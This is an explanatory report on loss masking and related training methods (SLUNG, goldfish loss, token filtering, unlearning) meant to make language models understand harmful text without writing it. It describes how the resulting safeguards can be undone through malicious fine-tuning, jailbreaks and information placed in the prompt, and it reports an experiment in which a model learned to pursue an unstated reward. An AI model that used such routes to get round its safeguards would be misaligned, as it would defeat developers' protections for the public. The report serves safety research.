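# Does training a model to understand dangerous text, but not to write it, keep it from being able to write it?

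## What is withheld, and what would it mean for the capability to be withheld too?

In comprehension-only training, a language model reads certain texts but never practises writing them. The texts might be abuse, phishing emails or dangerous laboratory protocols, which a developer wants the model to recognise and answer sensibly but not produce. They stay in the training data, and only what the training rewards changes. The developer hopes that the finished model will not write such material. If it does not, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not display it. It is hard to tell which is true, and the difference matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain.

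### How a language model learns to write

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the run and repeats the step. Training relies on the same prediction. The model receives text that already exists, and at each position the training program looks up how much probability the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty for that position, its loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the total for a text of T tokens as

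L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where i runs from 1 to T and θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine what it computes. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs about 0.7 and a probability of one in a thousand about 6.9. At 128 sample positions, Yuan and colleagues found that a model of the GPT-2 design, small by present standards, had an average loss of 4.0 on the true next token. Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary cost it 17.4.

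After each batch of text, the program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Reducing this loss is the generative objective. The formula doesn't refer to writing, but a model writes by choosing probable tokens, so one that gives high probability to a kind of text will tend to write it in a suitable context.

The weights are fixed once training ends, but the model computes new activations, the intermediate results on the way to a prediction, for each input. When a model "reads" an email, it turns the email into activations, which it can use to predict everything that comes after the email.

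Most of this learning happens in pretraining, when the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developing a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller, chosen set of data, to adapt the model to a task or change its behaviour. Whoever fine-tunes a finished model doesn't have to pay for the pretraining, so they can cheaply undo a safeguard that was expensive to develop.

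Who can fine-tune a model depends on how the company releases it. If people use the model through an app or a programming interface, the company can screen the text they send and receive. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights, so anyone can run the model in private, retrain it and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer cannot then recall it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones, and a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include what it can do after malicious fine-tuning.

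### Three ways to restrict a model

Yuan and colleagues point out that training uses every token twice, once as a target that the model must predict and again as context for predicting later tokens. If a web page reproduces a phishing email and then explains why the email is a fraud, a model in ordinary pretraining learns both to predict the words of the email and to use them when predicting the explanation.

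A developer can withhold the objective of predicting the high-risk text. The main technique is loss masking, in which the developer marks the high-risk tokens, here the email, and computes no loss on predicting them. The model still sees the email and is trained with the normal loss to predict the explanation. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proposed this method for risky pretraining text and called it SLUNG. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses masking for another purpose. A special marker appears throughout the training corpus, and no loss is computed on predicting it, so the model learns to respond to the marker without learning to emit it.

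Withholding the data is more drastic. Document filtering drops the whole page, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did in *Deep Ignorance* with biology text that might bear on weapons. Token removal replaces only the email with a placeholder and keeps the explanation. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried document filtering, token removal and loss masking, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

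The developer can instead let the model learn everything and suppress the result afterwards. Refusal training fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning alters it so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill, though many of the methods do less than the name implies. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes methods that remove the influence of training data on a model from methods that act on its outputs, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean only that the altered model is guaranteed to be indistinguishable, at least approximately, from one retrained without the data. A model that refuses, or whose activations turn to noise on the forbidden subject, does not meet that standard.

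Suppression has to hide or undo something that pretraining built, whereas a loss-masked model never received an update that rewarded it for predicting the email. The capability may therefore be absent, as Wang and colleagues argue when they say their method prevents models "from ever learning to generate undesired behaviors in the first place". But the email did shape the weights, through the loss on the explanation, and Rathi and Radford note that masking may let a model develop "non-trivial contextual representations" of the masked tokens. If those representations hold most of what a writer of phishing emails needs to know, and the model has learned to write fluent ordinary emails from the rest of the web, very little may be missing. Both arguments are plausible, and reasoning about the loss function cannot determine how much of the capability the model lacks.

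### Why keep the text at all

Even if filtering is cleaner, a developer might let a model read dangerous material, mostly so that the model can recognise it. Companies use language models to moderate content, and a chatbot should recognise an abusive or fraudulent message and respond accordingly. Wang and colleagues argue that models trained only on clean text are badly prepared for this. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports them, finding that filtering toxic text out of pretraining weakens a model's ability to identify toxicity and hurts its performance on most kinds of question answering. The researchers also mixed a clean web corpus with varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan. More toxic data made the base models more toxic, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on some toxic data were less toxic than those trained on none.

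The results were different for medicine, where Rathi and Radford trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The token-removal model, which had read almost no medical text, refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model pretrained on unfiltered data, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The loss-masked model refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model did worst, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

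Their explanation is that a model can easily tell a familiar subject from an unfamiliar one, which is enough for it to refuse the whole subject. Toxicity is harder to spot because abusive text consists largely of words the model has also seen in harmless text. However, models trained on filtered data could separate medical from non-medical text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. So the argument for letting a model read the material is strong where the harm lies in how people use common language, as with abuse and fraud, or where the model must make fine distinctions within a forbidden subject. It is weaker for specialist knowledge if the developer is willing to have the model refuse the whole subject.

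### What "cannot" can mean

Wang and colleagues wanted to train models that understand risky text "without being able to generate it". For toxicity, they measured the model's tendency to produce toxic continuations of test prompts, and they left resistance to deliberate attack for later work. This is a reasonable first experiment, but a tendency is different from an ability. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do "in specific conditions", and whether a restricted model can write risky text depends heavily on those conditions.

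In the weakest sense, a model cannot write phishing emails if it does not write them when people use it normally and ask plainly. A refusal-trained model usually passes this test, and so does a model that has the skill but whose prompts rarely call for it.

A stronger claim is that the model will not write dangerous text even when jailbroken. Jailbreaking means wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, for example by disguising a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts. A user can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models, which had little dangerous biology in their weights, could still use such information when it was in the prompt. The filtering therefore protected only against users who had neither the material nor a search tool to find it.

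In the strongest sense, the capability is withheld if nobody can get the model to write phishing emails without substantial new training. This sense matters a great deal for anyone who can change the weights, whether through an open release, a fine-tuning service or theft, but hardly at all for a user who can only type into a chat window. It also needs a number for how much training counts as "substantial", since a person with enough data and compute can teach almost any model almost anything.

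### Recovery cost, and a ratio

Recovery cost is the data and compute needed to bring a restricted model's generation up to that of a normally trained one. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure it in tokens. They fine-tune each model on medical papers and count the tokens until its loss on unseen papers matches the loss of a model pretrained on everything. They assume the attacker uses whichever learning rate and schedule reach that loss soonest. A model is tamper-resistant to the extent that its recovery cost stays high when someone can change its weights.

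Easy recovery does not by itself show that the capability was there all along, because the task may simply be easy to learn. Any model that writes good business letters needs to learn little more to write fraudulent ones, whatever it read in pretraining. To distinguish eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one, an experimenter needs a comparison model that certainly had to learn from scratch. The never-exposed model, trained in the same way but without the high-risk text, serves this purpose. Yoon and colleagues call for the same comparison in unlearning, for much the same reason. A model's failure to give an answer means little until one knows how a model without the data would have behaved.

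Dividing one cost by the other gives

R = (recovery cost of the comprehension-only model) ÷ (recovery cost of the never-exposed model)

If R is near 1, reading the dangerous text gave the model no head start in writing it, so training without the writing objective also withheld the capability. If R is near 0, the model has the capability, and the training only kept the model from showing it.

Suppose a developer pretrains three models of the same size on the same web text, including many phishing emails. One model is trained on all of the text and ends with a loss of 2.0 on phishing emails it has not seen. The never-exposed model is trained on the same text without the emails and ends at 3.0. The comprehension-only model receives the emails as input with their loss masked and also ends at 3.0, so the two restricted models are equally safe judged by these losses.

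Now an attacker fine-tunes both models on phishing emails of about 500 tokens each. The never-exposed model gets down to 2.0 after 10 million tokens, or 20,000 emails. If the comprehension-only model needs 9 million tokens, R is 0.9 and masking worked nearly as well as leaving the emails out. If it needs only 200,000 tokens, or 400 emails, R is 0.02, and the difference must come from what the model learned while reading. An R of 0.4 would mean the comprehension-only model had a real head start, but the attacker would still need 4 million tokens to train it.

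R is this report's way of putting the question so that an experiment could answer it, not a standard measure. The closest published measure is Glarou and Jaggi's ratio of the fine-tuning tokens a restricted model needs to the tokens a document-filtered model needs. They studied models actively trained away from medicine, for which such a ratio can rise well above 1. They did not test a model that is given the medical text in training with the loss on that text masked.

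Measuring R raises some practical problems. A filter always misses something, so a filtered model only approximates a never-exposed one. Loss is a convenient proxy for the ability to write, but Rathi and Radford caution that it is a "privileged" measure for loss masking, which intervenes on loss itself, so they also test their largest models on questions. And because R is a ratio, it doesn't show how much training a model needs to acquire the capability. If learning from scratch takes little training, a model can score a perfect 1 and still offer little protection. For example, the billion-parameter filtered model in *DETER* caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers.

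## How is a model trained to understand text without being trained to write it?

The most direct attempt to train a model to understand text but not write it is SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), which Wang and colleagues published in May 2025. They changed the training loss on tokens that a classifier had labelled risky and kept the rest of pretraining the same. Then they measured how toxic the model's output was and how well its activations separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

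### One loss for safe tokens, another for risky ones

The method starts with labels. A classifier goes through each training document X and gives every token xᵢ a label lᵢ, which is 1 if the token is high-risk and 0 if it is low-risk. In practice the classifier judges spans of text, such as sentences, and each token takes the label of its span. The loss for the document is

L(θ, X) = −Σ [ 1(lᵢ = 1) · f_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + 1(lᵢ = 0) · log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

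where the sum runs over all the tokens in the document. The symbol 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't, so only one of the two terms counts for any token. For a low-risk token, that term is log p_θ, as in ordinary training. For a high-risk token, f_θ takes its place. The developer can choose any f_θ that doesn't reward the model for predicting the token.

Wang and colleagues tried two versions of f_θ. The masked variant sets f_θ to 0, which is loss masking. The unlikelihood variant sets it to log(1 − p_θ), so the loss rises with the probability the model assigns to the risky token.

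Suppose a forum post reads "He called her an idiot and the moderators banned him", and the classifier has marked only "idiot". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.05, the loss in ordinary training is 3.0, and the next update raises the probability. Masking sets the loss at this position to zero, so it doesn't push the probability up or down. With unlikelihood training, the loss is −log 0.95, or about 0.05, and the update lowers the probability. This loss increases with the word's probability, reaching 2.3 at a probability of 0.9. All three methods apply the normal loss to "banned", which a model can predict better if it represents "idiot" as an insult.

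That last step is supposed to teach the model to understand the risky text, but it only works if the safe text that follows depends on the risky text. When a post ends in abuse, or moves on to something unrelated, training with a masked loss does little to teach the model what the abuse meant.

The stated goal is a model with high perplexity on risky text and low perplexity on the safe text around it. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a perplexity of 11 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Only the unlikelihood variant pushes up perplexity on risky text. With masking, that perplexity depends on the rest of the training, and a model that has learned English from billions of harmless sentences may already predict many insults fairly well.

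### Toxic comments in the last stretch of pretraining

Wang and colleagues used OLMo 1B for their main experiment, a model with about a billion weights whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Because training from scratch would have cost too much, they resumed pretraining from a late checkpoint and ran the remaining 1,020 steps, about 4 billion tokens, with the original settings. OLMo was also suitable because its developers had filtered its training corpus, Dolma, for toxicity, so the model had seen little toxic text before the experiment.

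Into those 4 billion tokens the researchers mixed about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts from 2023, choosing only documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence from 0 to 1. Sentences below 0.0001 counted as not toxic and those above 0.99 as definitely toxic, with a very wide band of "possibly toxic" in between. Nearly half of the Reddit text fell into the harmless group, since even an abusive thread consists largely of ordinary sentences. The five models differed in what they did with each group:

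| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) | Perplexity on new, harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo 1B) | absent | absent | absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | normal loss | absent | absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | normal loss | normal loss | normal loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | normal loss | masked | masked | 17.14 |
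| Unlikelihood SLUNG | normal loss | normal loss | unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

The two SLUNG models therefore differ in more than their loss. The unlikelihood model was trained to write 81 million tokens of possibly toxic text, because penalising those tokens as well had slightly damaged the model. A classifier's mistakes also do more harm with unlikelihood. If a harmless sentence is flagged, masking deprives the model of a little training, whereas unlikelihood teaches it to avoid good English. The last column shows some of this harm. Training on Reddit made the masked model better than the control at predicting harmless Reddit text, but the unlikelihood model got only about half of that improvement. On Dolma text, perplexity was 10.82 or 10.83 for all four models that trained on Reddit.

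The researchers measured generation by giving each model the openings of 2,000 texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and having Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rate the continuations. They measured understanding by training linear probes on the models' last-layer activations to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, using 8,000 comments for training and 2,000 for testing. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

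The toxic baseline wrote by far the most toxic continuations. The control wrote the least toxic ones but had the worst probe scores, and training on harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve those scores. Both SLUNG models had better probe scores and much less toxic output than the toxic baseline, which was trained to write everything it read. No other model beat either of them on both measures. This still held after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on 150,000 examples of following instructions, which raised all their probe scores. So masking worked as intended for ordinary use, at least in a small model, and it did so in three runs with different selections of Reddit posts.

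In a smaller experiment, the researchers varied the amount of toxic Reddit text from 20 to 320 million tokens, or up to almost a third of the training data. They trained on 1 billion tokens, with a single run per setting. More toxic text improved probe scores for both the toxic baseline and the masked model, but the unlikelihood model kept up only at the lower amounts. The masked model's output also became more toxic as the amount increased, though much less than the toxic baseline's. The masked model's toxicity may have increased because the classifier missed some toxic sentences, so the model trained on them with the normal loss, or because reading abusive text makes a model somewhat more likely to write it even when it isn't trained to.

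### How much of this is about ability?

The toxicity test measured the model's tendency to write toxic text, and it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. A model that ranks an insult second at every step would produce no insults on such a test, but a user who samples a few hundred continuations would get many. Wang and colleagues also give perplexities for Dolma and for harmless Reddit posts, but not for toxic text. This omission is odd because they define success as high perplexity on risky text.

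They also didn't try to fine-tune the ability back in, even though they had already built the models needed to estimate R. Their low-risk baseline is close to a never-exposed model because it went through the same training without the toxic sentences. They could have fine-tuned it and the masked model on toxic comments and counted how many tokens each needed to match the toxic baseline. Comparing the counts would have shown how much reading toxic text speeds up learning to write it.

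They also did not run jailbreak tests or pretrain a model from scratch. They argue that a fair jailbreak test needs control over the whole training set, to be sure that the model never trains on risky text with the normal loss. Adding the mask late could make it much less effective. When Rathi and Radford masked medical text, starting the mask 40% of the way through pretraining made it roughly ten times less effective than using it from the beginning. The late start is less of a problem for OLMo, because Dolma's filter had already removed most toxic text from the earlier training data. But a developer who pretrains on the unfiltered web and adds a mask near the end should not expect results as good as those of the Reddit experiment.

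Wang and colleagues kept the toxic text so that their models would handle abuse better, but they also didn't test whether the instruction-tuned models gave better replies to abusive users or moderated content better when asked. They relied on the probes instead. How well a probe's score measures what a model can do is a separate question.

### Authors the model could describe but did not name

The second experiment is closer to a test of knowledge. Wang and colleagues designed it with copyright in mind, since a developer might want a model to learn about a protected work without reproducing it. In place of protected works they used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, who could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers without the questions and labelled the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model the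 questions and counted how many replies contained any invented author's first or last name. GPT-4o graded the replies for factual accuracy.

| Model | Replies containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, not fine-tuned | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct training on full answers | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

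The SLUNG models gave about three quarters as many fully correct answers as the directly trained model and hardly ever wrote a name. When asked what Roshni Rahman is best known for, the directly trained model began its reply with her name, while the masked model began "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit", which is correct.

The first row of the table shows that the measure does not track knowledge of the names. The untouched model had not encountered these authors in training, yet it wrote their names in more than half of its replies. Most of the questions contain the names, and, as Wang and colleagues note, the model copied them. Direct training on the names then lowered the figure to 34.3%, when it should have raised a measure of that knowledge.

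So the fall to 4.1% is mostly a fall in copying, and it is very unlikely that the masked model had lost the ability to copy a word from the question. More likely, it had learned a different way to begin its replies. Many TOFU answers open with the author's name, and masking removes those openings from the loss. Answers that open with "She" or "As a writer" still count, so the model learns to begin its replies that way. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to produce certain tokens is enough to discourage a model from producing them. That seems right, but the model may still be able to produce them.

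A model can learn to copy a piece of text without learning to recall it. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to rewrite emails, some of which came with an invented four-digit code that the model had to include in its reply. When the original email also contained the code, the models learned to copy it from there, and they could not recall it once it was removed, even after very many repetitions in training. When the original email left the code out, the models had to learn it from the surrounding text, and their recall could become reliable. The researchers recommend testing a model with the secret visible, hidden and swapped for another.

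Most TOFU questions give the author's name, so they match only the first of these tests. Some describe an author, such as by place and date of birth, and ask for the full name, which is a good way to find out whether the model has stored the name. But Wang and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately. The masked model might well have failed them, since its training rewarded it only for getting from names to facts, not from facts to names. That failure would have been much better evidence of a missing ability than a reply that uses "she".

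### An earlier mask, against reciting

Masking had already worked well against a narrower problem, models reciting their training data, which can infringe copyright or expose private information. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the goldfish loss, which skips about one token in every k, though the model still reads all of them. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns the few tokens before each position into a number, determines which tokens to skip, so the loss skips the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If the skipped tokens varied between copies, the model would eventually learn the whole passage. A risk classifier has a similar weakness when it flags one version of a text but misses a close paraphrase.

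The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles, a setup that strongly encourages memorisation. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the normal loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirmed the effect in models of up to 8 billion parameters, even when the loss skipped only 2% of tokens. On a scale where 1 means perfect recitation, its largest normally trained model scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

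A model may fail to recite a text even if it can guess most of the tokens it was never trained to predict, because recitation requires every token to be right. Hans and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each token right with probability 0.999 recites 256 tokens without a mistake 77% of the time. If training skips every third token, and the model guesses the skipped ones correctly with probability 0.95 from its general grasp of language, the chance of a perfect recitation drops to about 1%. So a failure to recite doesn't prove that the model can't produce what it was never trained to predict.

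An insult or a phishing email has no single correct wording, so a model that guesses masked tokens that well could easily write one. SLUNG masks whole sentences, while the goldfish loss leaves small gaps, and a missing sentence should be much harder to guess than a missing word. Even so, the goldfish loss's success at preventing recitation is weak evidence that masking removes a skill. The goldfish models still learned from the articles, since adding Wikipedia to the training data improved their answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, as much as it improved the normally trained model's. Hans and colleagues don't guarantee that the method prevents extraction, and an attacker could often still tell whether a given article had been in the training data.

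### What researchers did with masking in 2026

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) take the opposite approach to SLUNG by training the model to predict hazardous sentences with the normal loss. They put a special marker before these sentences and mask the loss only on the marker. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it isn't. The provider keeps the marker secret.

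In Lee and colleagues' main 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, while average accuracy on ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained on refusals without the marked answers got 1.9% of the hazardous questions right, but its average on the other subjects dropped to 47.9%. Across repeated runs, the models that kept more of the hazardous knowledge also refused more selectively. Lee and colleagues leave the capability in place, and they exclude attackers who have the weights. Their results make a fair case against withholding the writing objective at all if a company serves its model only through an interface, but they don't support that choice for an open-weight release.

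Masking the loss on a marker can itself affect how a model behaves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* compares two 120-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether training masked that loss. Both behaved equally well at first. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model trained with masking was markedly safer in ordinary use, and the researchers say they don't know why.

Yuan and colleagues, who cite SLUNG among the methods that act on a token's own loss, tested what such a mask fails to prevent. They replaced about a tenth of the training tokens with plausible but wrong words, which made the models worse at predicting clean text. They then masked the loss on exactly those words, more accurately than any real classifier could, although this also removed a tenth of the prediction targets. Masking repaired none of the damage. One model did as well as its unmasked counterpart,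 and the other did slightly worse. When the researchers instead kept the loss and flagged each wrong word, so that the model could allow for its unreliability when predicting later words, they repaired about 40% of the damage. They measured the harm to clean prediction, not the models' ability to produce the wrong words. But most of what the models learned from those words came from reading them, which masking did not prevent.

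## What does a model learn about tokens it is never trained to predict?

Loss masking removes the training signal for writing a token but leaves the signal for reading it. Both signals reach the weights through gradients, which measure how fast the loss would rise if a number in the model rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Following the gradients shows that a model can learn a great deal about a masked token as input, but as output it learns only that the token doesn't come next in the text it is trained to predict.

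### How later text trains the reading of a masked token

A language model first looks up each token's input embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer then computes a hidden state for that position, using attention to draw on the hidden states at earlier positions. A position's hidden states are its activations. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token, so in "He called her an idiot and the moderators banned him" it predicts "idiot" at the position of "an".

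If a developer masks the loss on "idiot", the model isn't trained to predict the word at that position. But the model attends back to "idiot" when it predicts the later word "banned", so the loss on "banned" sends a gradient through attention to the hidden states at "idiot" and on to its embedding. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe this path in *EKLAV* for a method that masks written-out reasoning. Wang and colleagues make the same point about SLUNG, where a risky token's hidden state is trained only to help predict low-risk tokens.

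Each layer attends to hidden states from the layer below, so the top hidden state at a position affects only the prediction of the next token. In the middle of a masked sentence, the next token is masked too, so no gradient reaches the top state. The lower layers learn to represent the sentence, but the last step, from representation to next word, isn't trained there. That step still gets plenty of training at other positions, and the model uses the same weights at every position.

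A model can learn from tokens it is never trained to predict. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to rank tables by their relevance to a question, using examples in which a larger model had written out its reasoning. One version was trained with the reasoning in its input but a loss only on the final ranking, and another was trained without the reasoning. Neither version was given any reasoning at test time. On four benchmarks kept out of training, the version trained with the reasoning averaged 90.5 out of 100 and the other 85.0, although a single benchmark of airline tables accounts for most of the difference.

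The models did not pick up the larger model's way of writing, though. In a related task, judging whether a passage is relevant, a model trained to reproduce the reasoning typically gave its first verdict 37% of the way through its own reasoning. The model that had only read the reasoning typically did so 85% of the way through, and wrote over a third less. It also ranked passages better, but the researchers had moved half of the reasoning into the prompt as a hint. When they only masked that half, the model scored slightly lower than the one trained to reproduce it (30.3 against 31.5), so the model trained to write the reasoning probably learned something it wouldn't have learned from reading alone.

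### What happens to the token as an output

To make a prediction, the model computes a score z_v, called a logit, for every token v in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

p(v) = exp(z_v) ÷ Σ exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. If the token that really comes next is t, the loss is

L = −log p(t) = −z_t + log Σ exp(z_u)

The derivative of the second term with respect to z_v is exp(z_v) ÷ Σ exp(z_u), which is p(v) again. The first term adds −1 if v is the target and nothing otherwise. The gradient on the logit of v is therefore

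p(v) − 1, if v is the target

p(v), if v is any other token

Gradient descent raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p(t), where p(t) is the probability the model gives the target, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. A masked position has no loss, so it doesn't change any logits. A token that the developer always masks is never a target, so training only pushes its logit down, and pushes less as the token becomes less probable.

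Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is "you", "rock" and "stink". The developer masks "stink" wherever it occurs and trains the model on the harmless sentence "you rock". The first column below shows the model's initial probabilities for the token after "you". To keep the arithmetic simple, each training step changes the logits directly, by exactly the size of the gradient.

| Next word | Probability at first | Gradient on its logit | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
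|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| stink | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| you | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.003 |

The probability of "stink" falls, but so does the probability of "you", which nobody masked. The model has learned to predict "rock" next, rather than to avoid "stink" in particular. The suppression also slows down over time. The first step cuts the probability of "stink" by more than a third, but later, cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many steps. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most words have a tiny probability at most positions, so training pushes them down only very slightly from the start.

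If the model now reads "you stink" with the loss masked, nothing changes. In ordinary training from the original probabilities, the same sentence would have raised the logit of "stink" by 0.70, more than twice as much as "you rock" lowered it.

SLUNG's unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p(v)), also gives a gradient of p(v) on the risky token's logit, as training on harmless text does. But it lowers the logit at the positions where the risky token occurs, and p(v) is likely to be high there. Masking suppresses the token only in harmless contexts, where the model was already less likely to write it.

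How far that suppression spreads depends on the hidden states. A model computes the logit of v as the dot product of the top hidden state h and the token's output vector w_v. When v isn't the target, training moves w_v away from h by an amount proportional to p(v). An always-masked token's output vector therefore moves away from the hidden states of harmless passages. This also makes the token less likely in an abusive thread if the hidden states there are similar, but has little effect if they point in a different direction.

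### Words that are masked in one place and trained in another

Very few words are risky in every context. "Stink" can be an insult in one post and describe old fish in another, and a phishing email consists almost entirely of words like "account" and "confirm" that a useful model has to write. Each unmasked use makes the word a target and pushes its logit up with strength 1 − p(v), which is close to the maximum of 1 when the word is improbable. The word therefore still gets a good output vector, and masking can affect only the contexts in which the model uses it.

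With enough training, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the unmasked text. "Stink" would become very unlikely after "you" and stay likely after "old fish". A developer can't easily predict how the model will generalise to a context that resembles both.

SLUNG masks whole sentences, but most of their words are common, so the model still learns those words from other text. It misses practice at combining them into abuse, though it may be able to make up for much of that by learning from other angry or persuasive writing.

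### When input and output share one embedding

Some models use the same vector as a token's input embedding and its output vector. In those models, reading and writing aren't cleanly separate, even for a token that is always masked from the loss. The loss on later text trains the vector to represent the token's meaning, while training on harmless text pushes the vector away from the hidden states that text produces.

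Suppose reading many masked posts makes the vector for "idiot" equal to 0.9 times the vector for "fool", a word the developer didn't mask. In a context where "fool" has a logit of 4, "idiot" has a logit of 3.6, so it is about two thirds as probable as "fool" even though the model was never trained to write it. If such a context occurs in unmasked text, training will lower the probability of "idiot" there, and quite strongly because that probability is high. This also changes the vector the model uses to read the word. The developer might then get a model that understands the word a little worse and can still write it.

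If a model has separate input and output vectors for each token, a new token that is always masked from the loss starts with a random output vector, and training only pushes that vector away from the hidden states used to predict other tokens. The model could understand the token thoroughly and still have no useful way to produce it. But it would lack only one useful output vector, usually a few thousand numbers in a model with billions of weights.

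### Is the suppression only near the output?

These derivations suggest that the suppression may sit mostly near the output, since later text trains the lower layers to represent masked content and only the final step of predicting it is not trained. If so, a little fine-tuning could reverse the suppression. This is still a hypothesis, because the gradients show which weights can change, not what a trained model ends up computing. A direct test would be to fine-tune only the output vectors or the last layers of a loss-masked model, do the same to a model never exposed to the material, and compare how quickly each learns to write it.

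Research on the order in which facts are stated gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, noticed that a model fine-tuned on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not predict the name when asked who the mayor had been. More generally, training on "a is b" did not make "b is a" more likely, a failure known as the reversal curse. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace it to next-token prediction. Learning to predict b from a does not teach a model to predict a from b, even though both follow from the same facts about how often a and b occur together. They found that larger models don't reliably overcome the problem.

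A masked name is in the same position, since SLUNG trained the model to predict an author's books from the name but never the name from the books. Fine-tuning the last layers might not help the model much, because it may have no link from books to name in any layer.

The reversal curse doesn't seem to apply where a model can work out the reverse direction. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to compute simple functions such as x + 14 from examples, and the model could then often find the input that gives a stated output. The paper suggests this worked because the functions were simple and the model already understood inversion from pretraining. So masking is probably better at withholding arbitrary details, such as names, codes or exact quantities, than at withholding a skill that a model can assemble from things it already knows.

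### Three ways the content gets through

All of this assumes the mask covers everything it should. In practice, the model can also learn masked content from text it is trained to predict as usual.

Unmasked text often repeats the content of the masked text. If a web page reproduces a phishing email and then explains that the email "asks the reader to confirm a password on a copied bank page", the model is trained to write the explanation, including the method of the fraud. A developer can't simply remove such explanations, because they teach the model to understand the email, and text that depends closely on an email tends to repeat its contents.

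Training a model on a description of a behaviour can be enough to make it produce that behaviour. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. They then asked the model to reply as each chatbot. With 300 identical copies of each description, it behaved correctly at most 6% of the time, against 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases, the figure rose to 17%. That is still low, but the paraphrases are more realistic because real web text repeats important facts in many wordings. The model was already familiar with the tasks, such as writing German.

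The descriptions mattered more when further training rewarded the behaviour. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues rewarded LLaMA-7B for writing positive film reviews, and about ten times as much for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never discovered the larger reward. Both could presumably write some German, but only the first had been trained on text about when to use it. If masked training leaves descriptions of a dangerous behaviour in place, it may give an attacker a similar head start.

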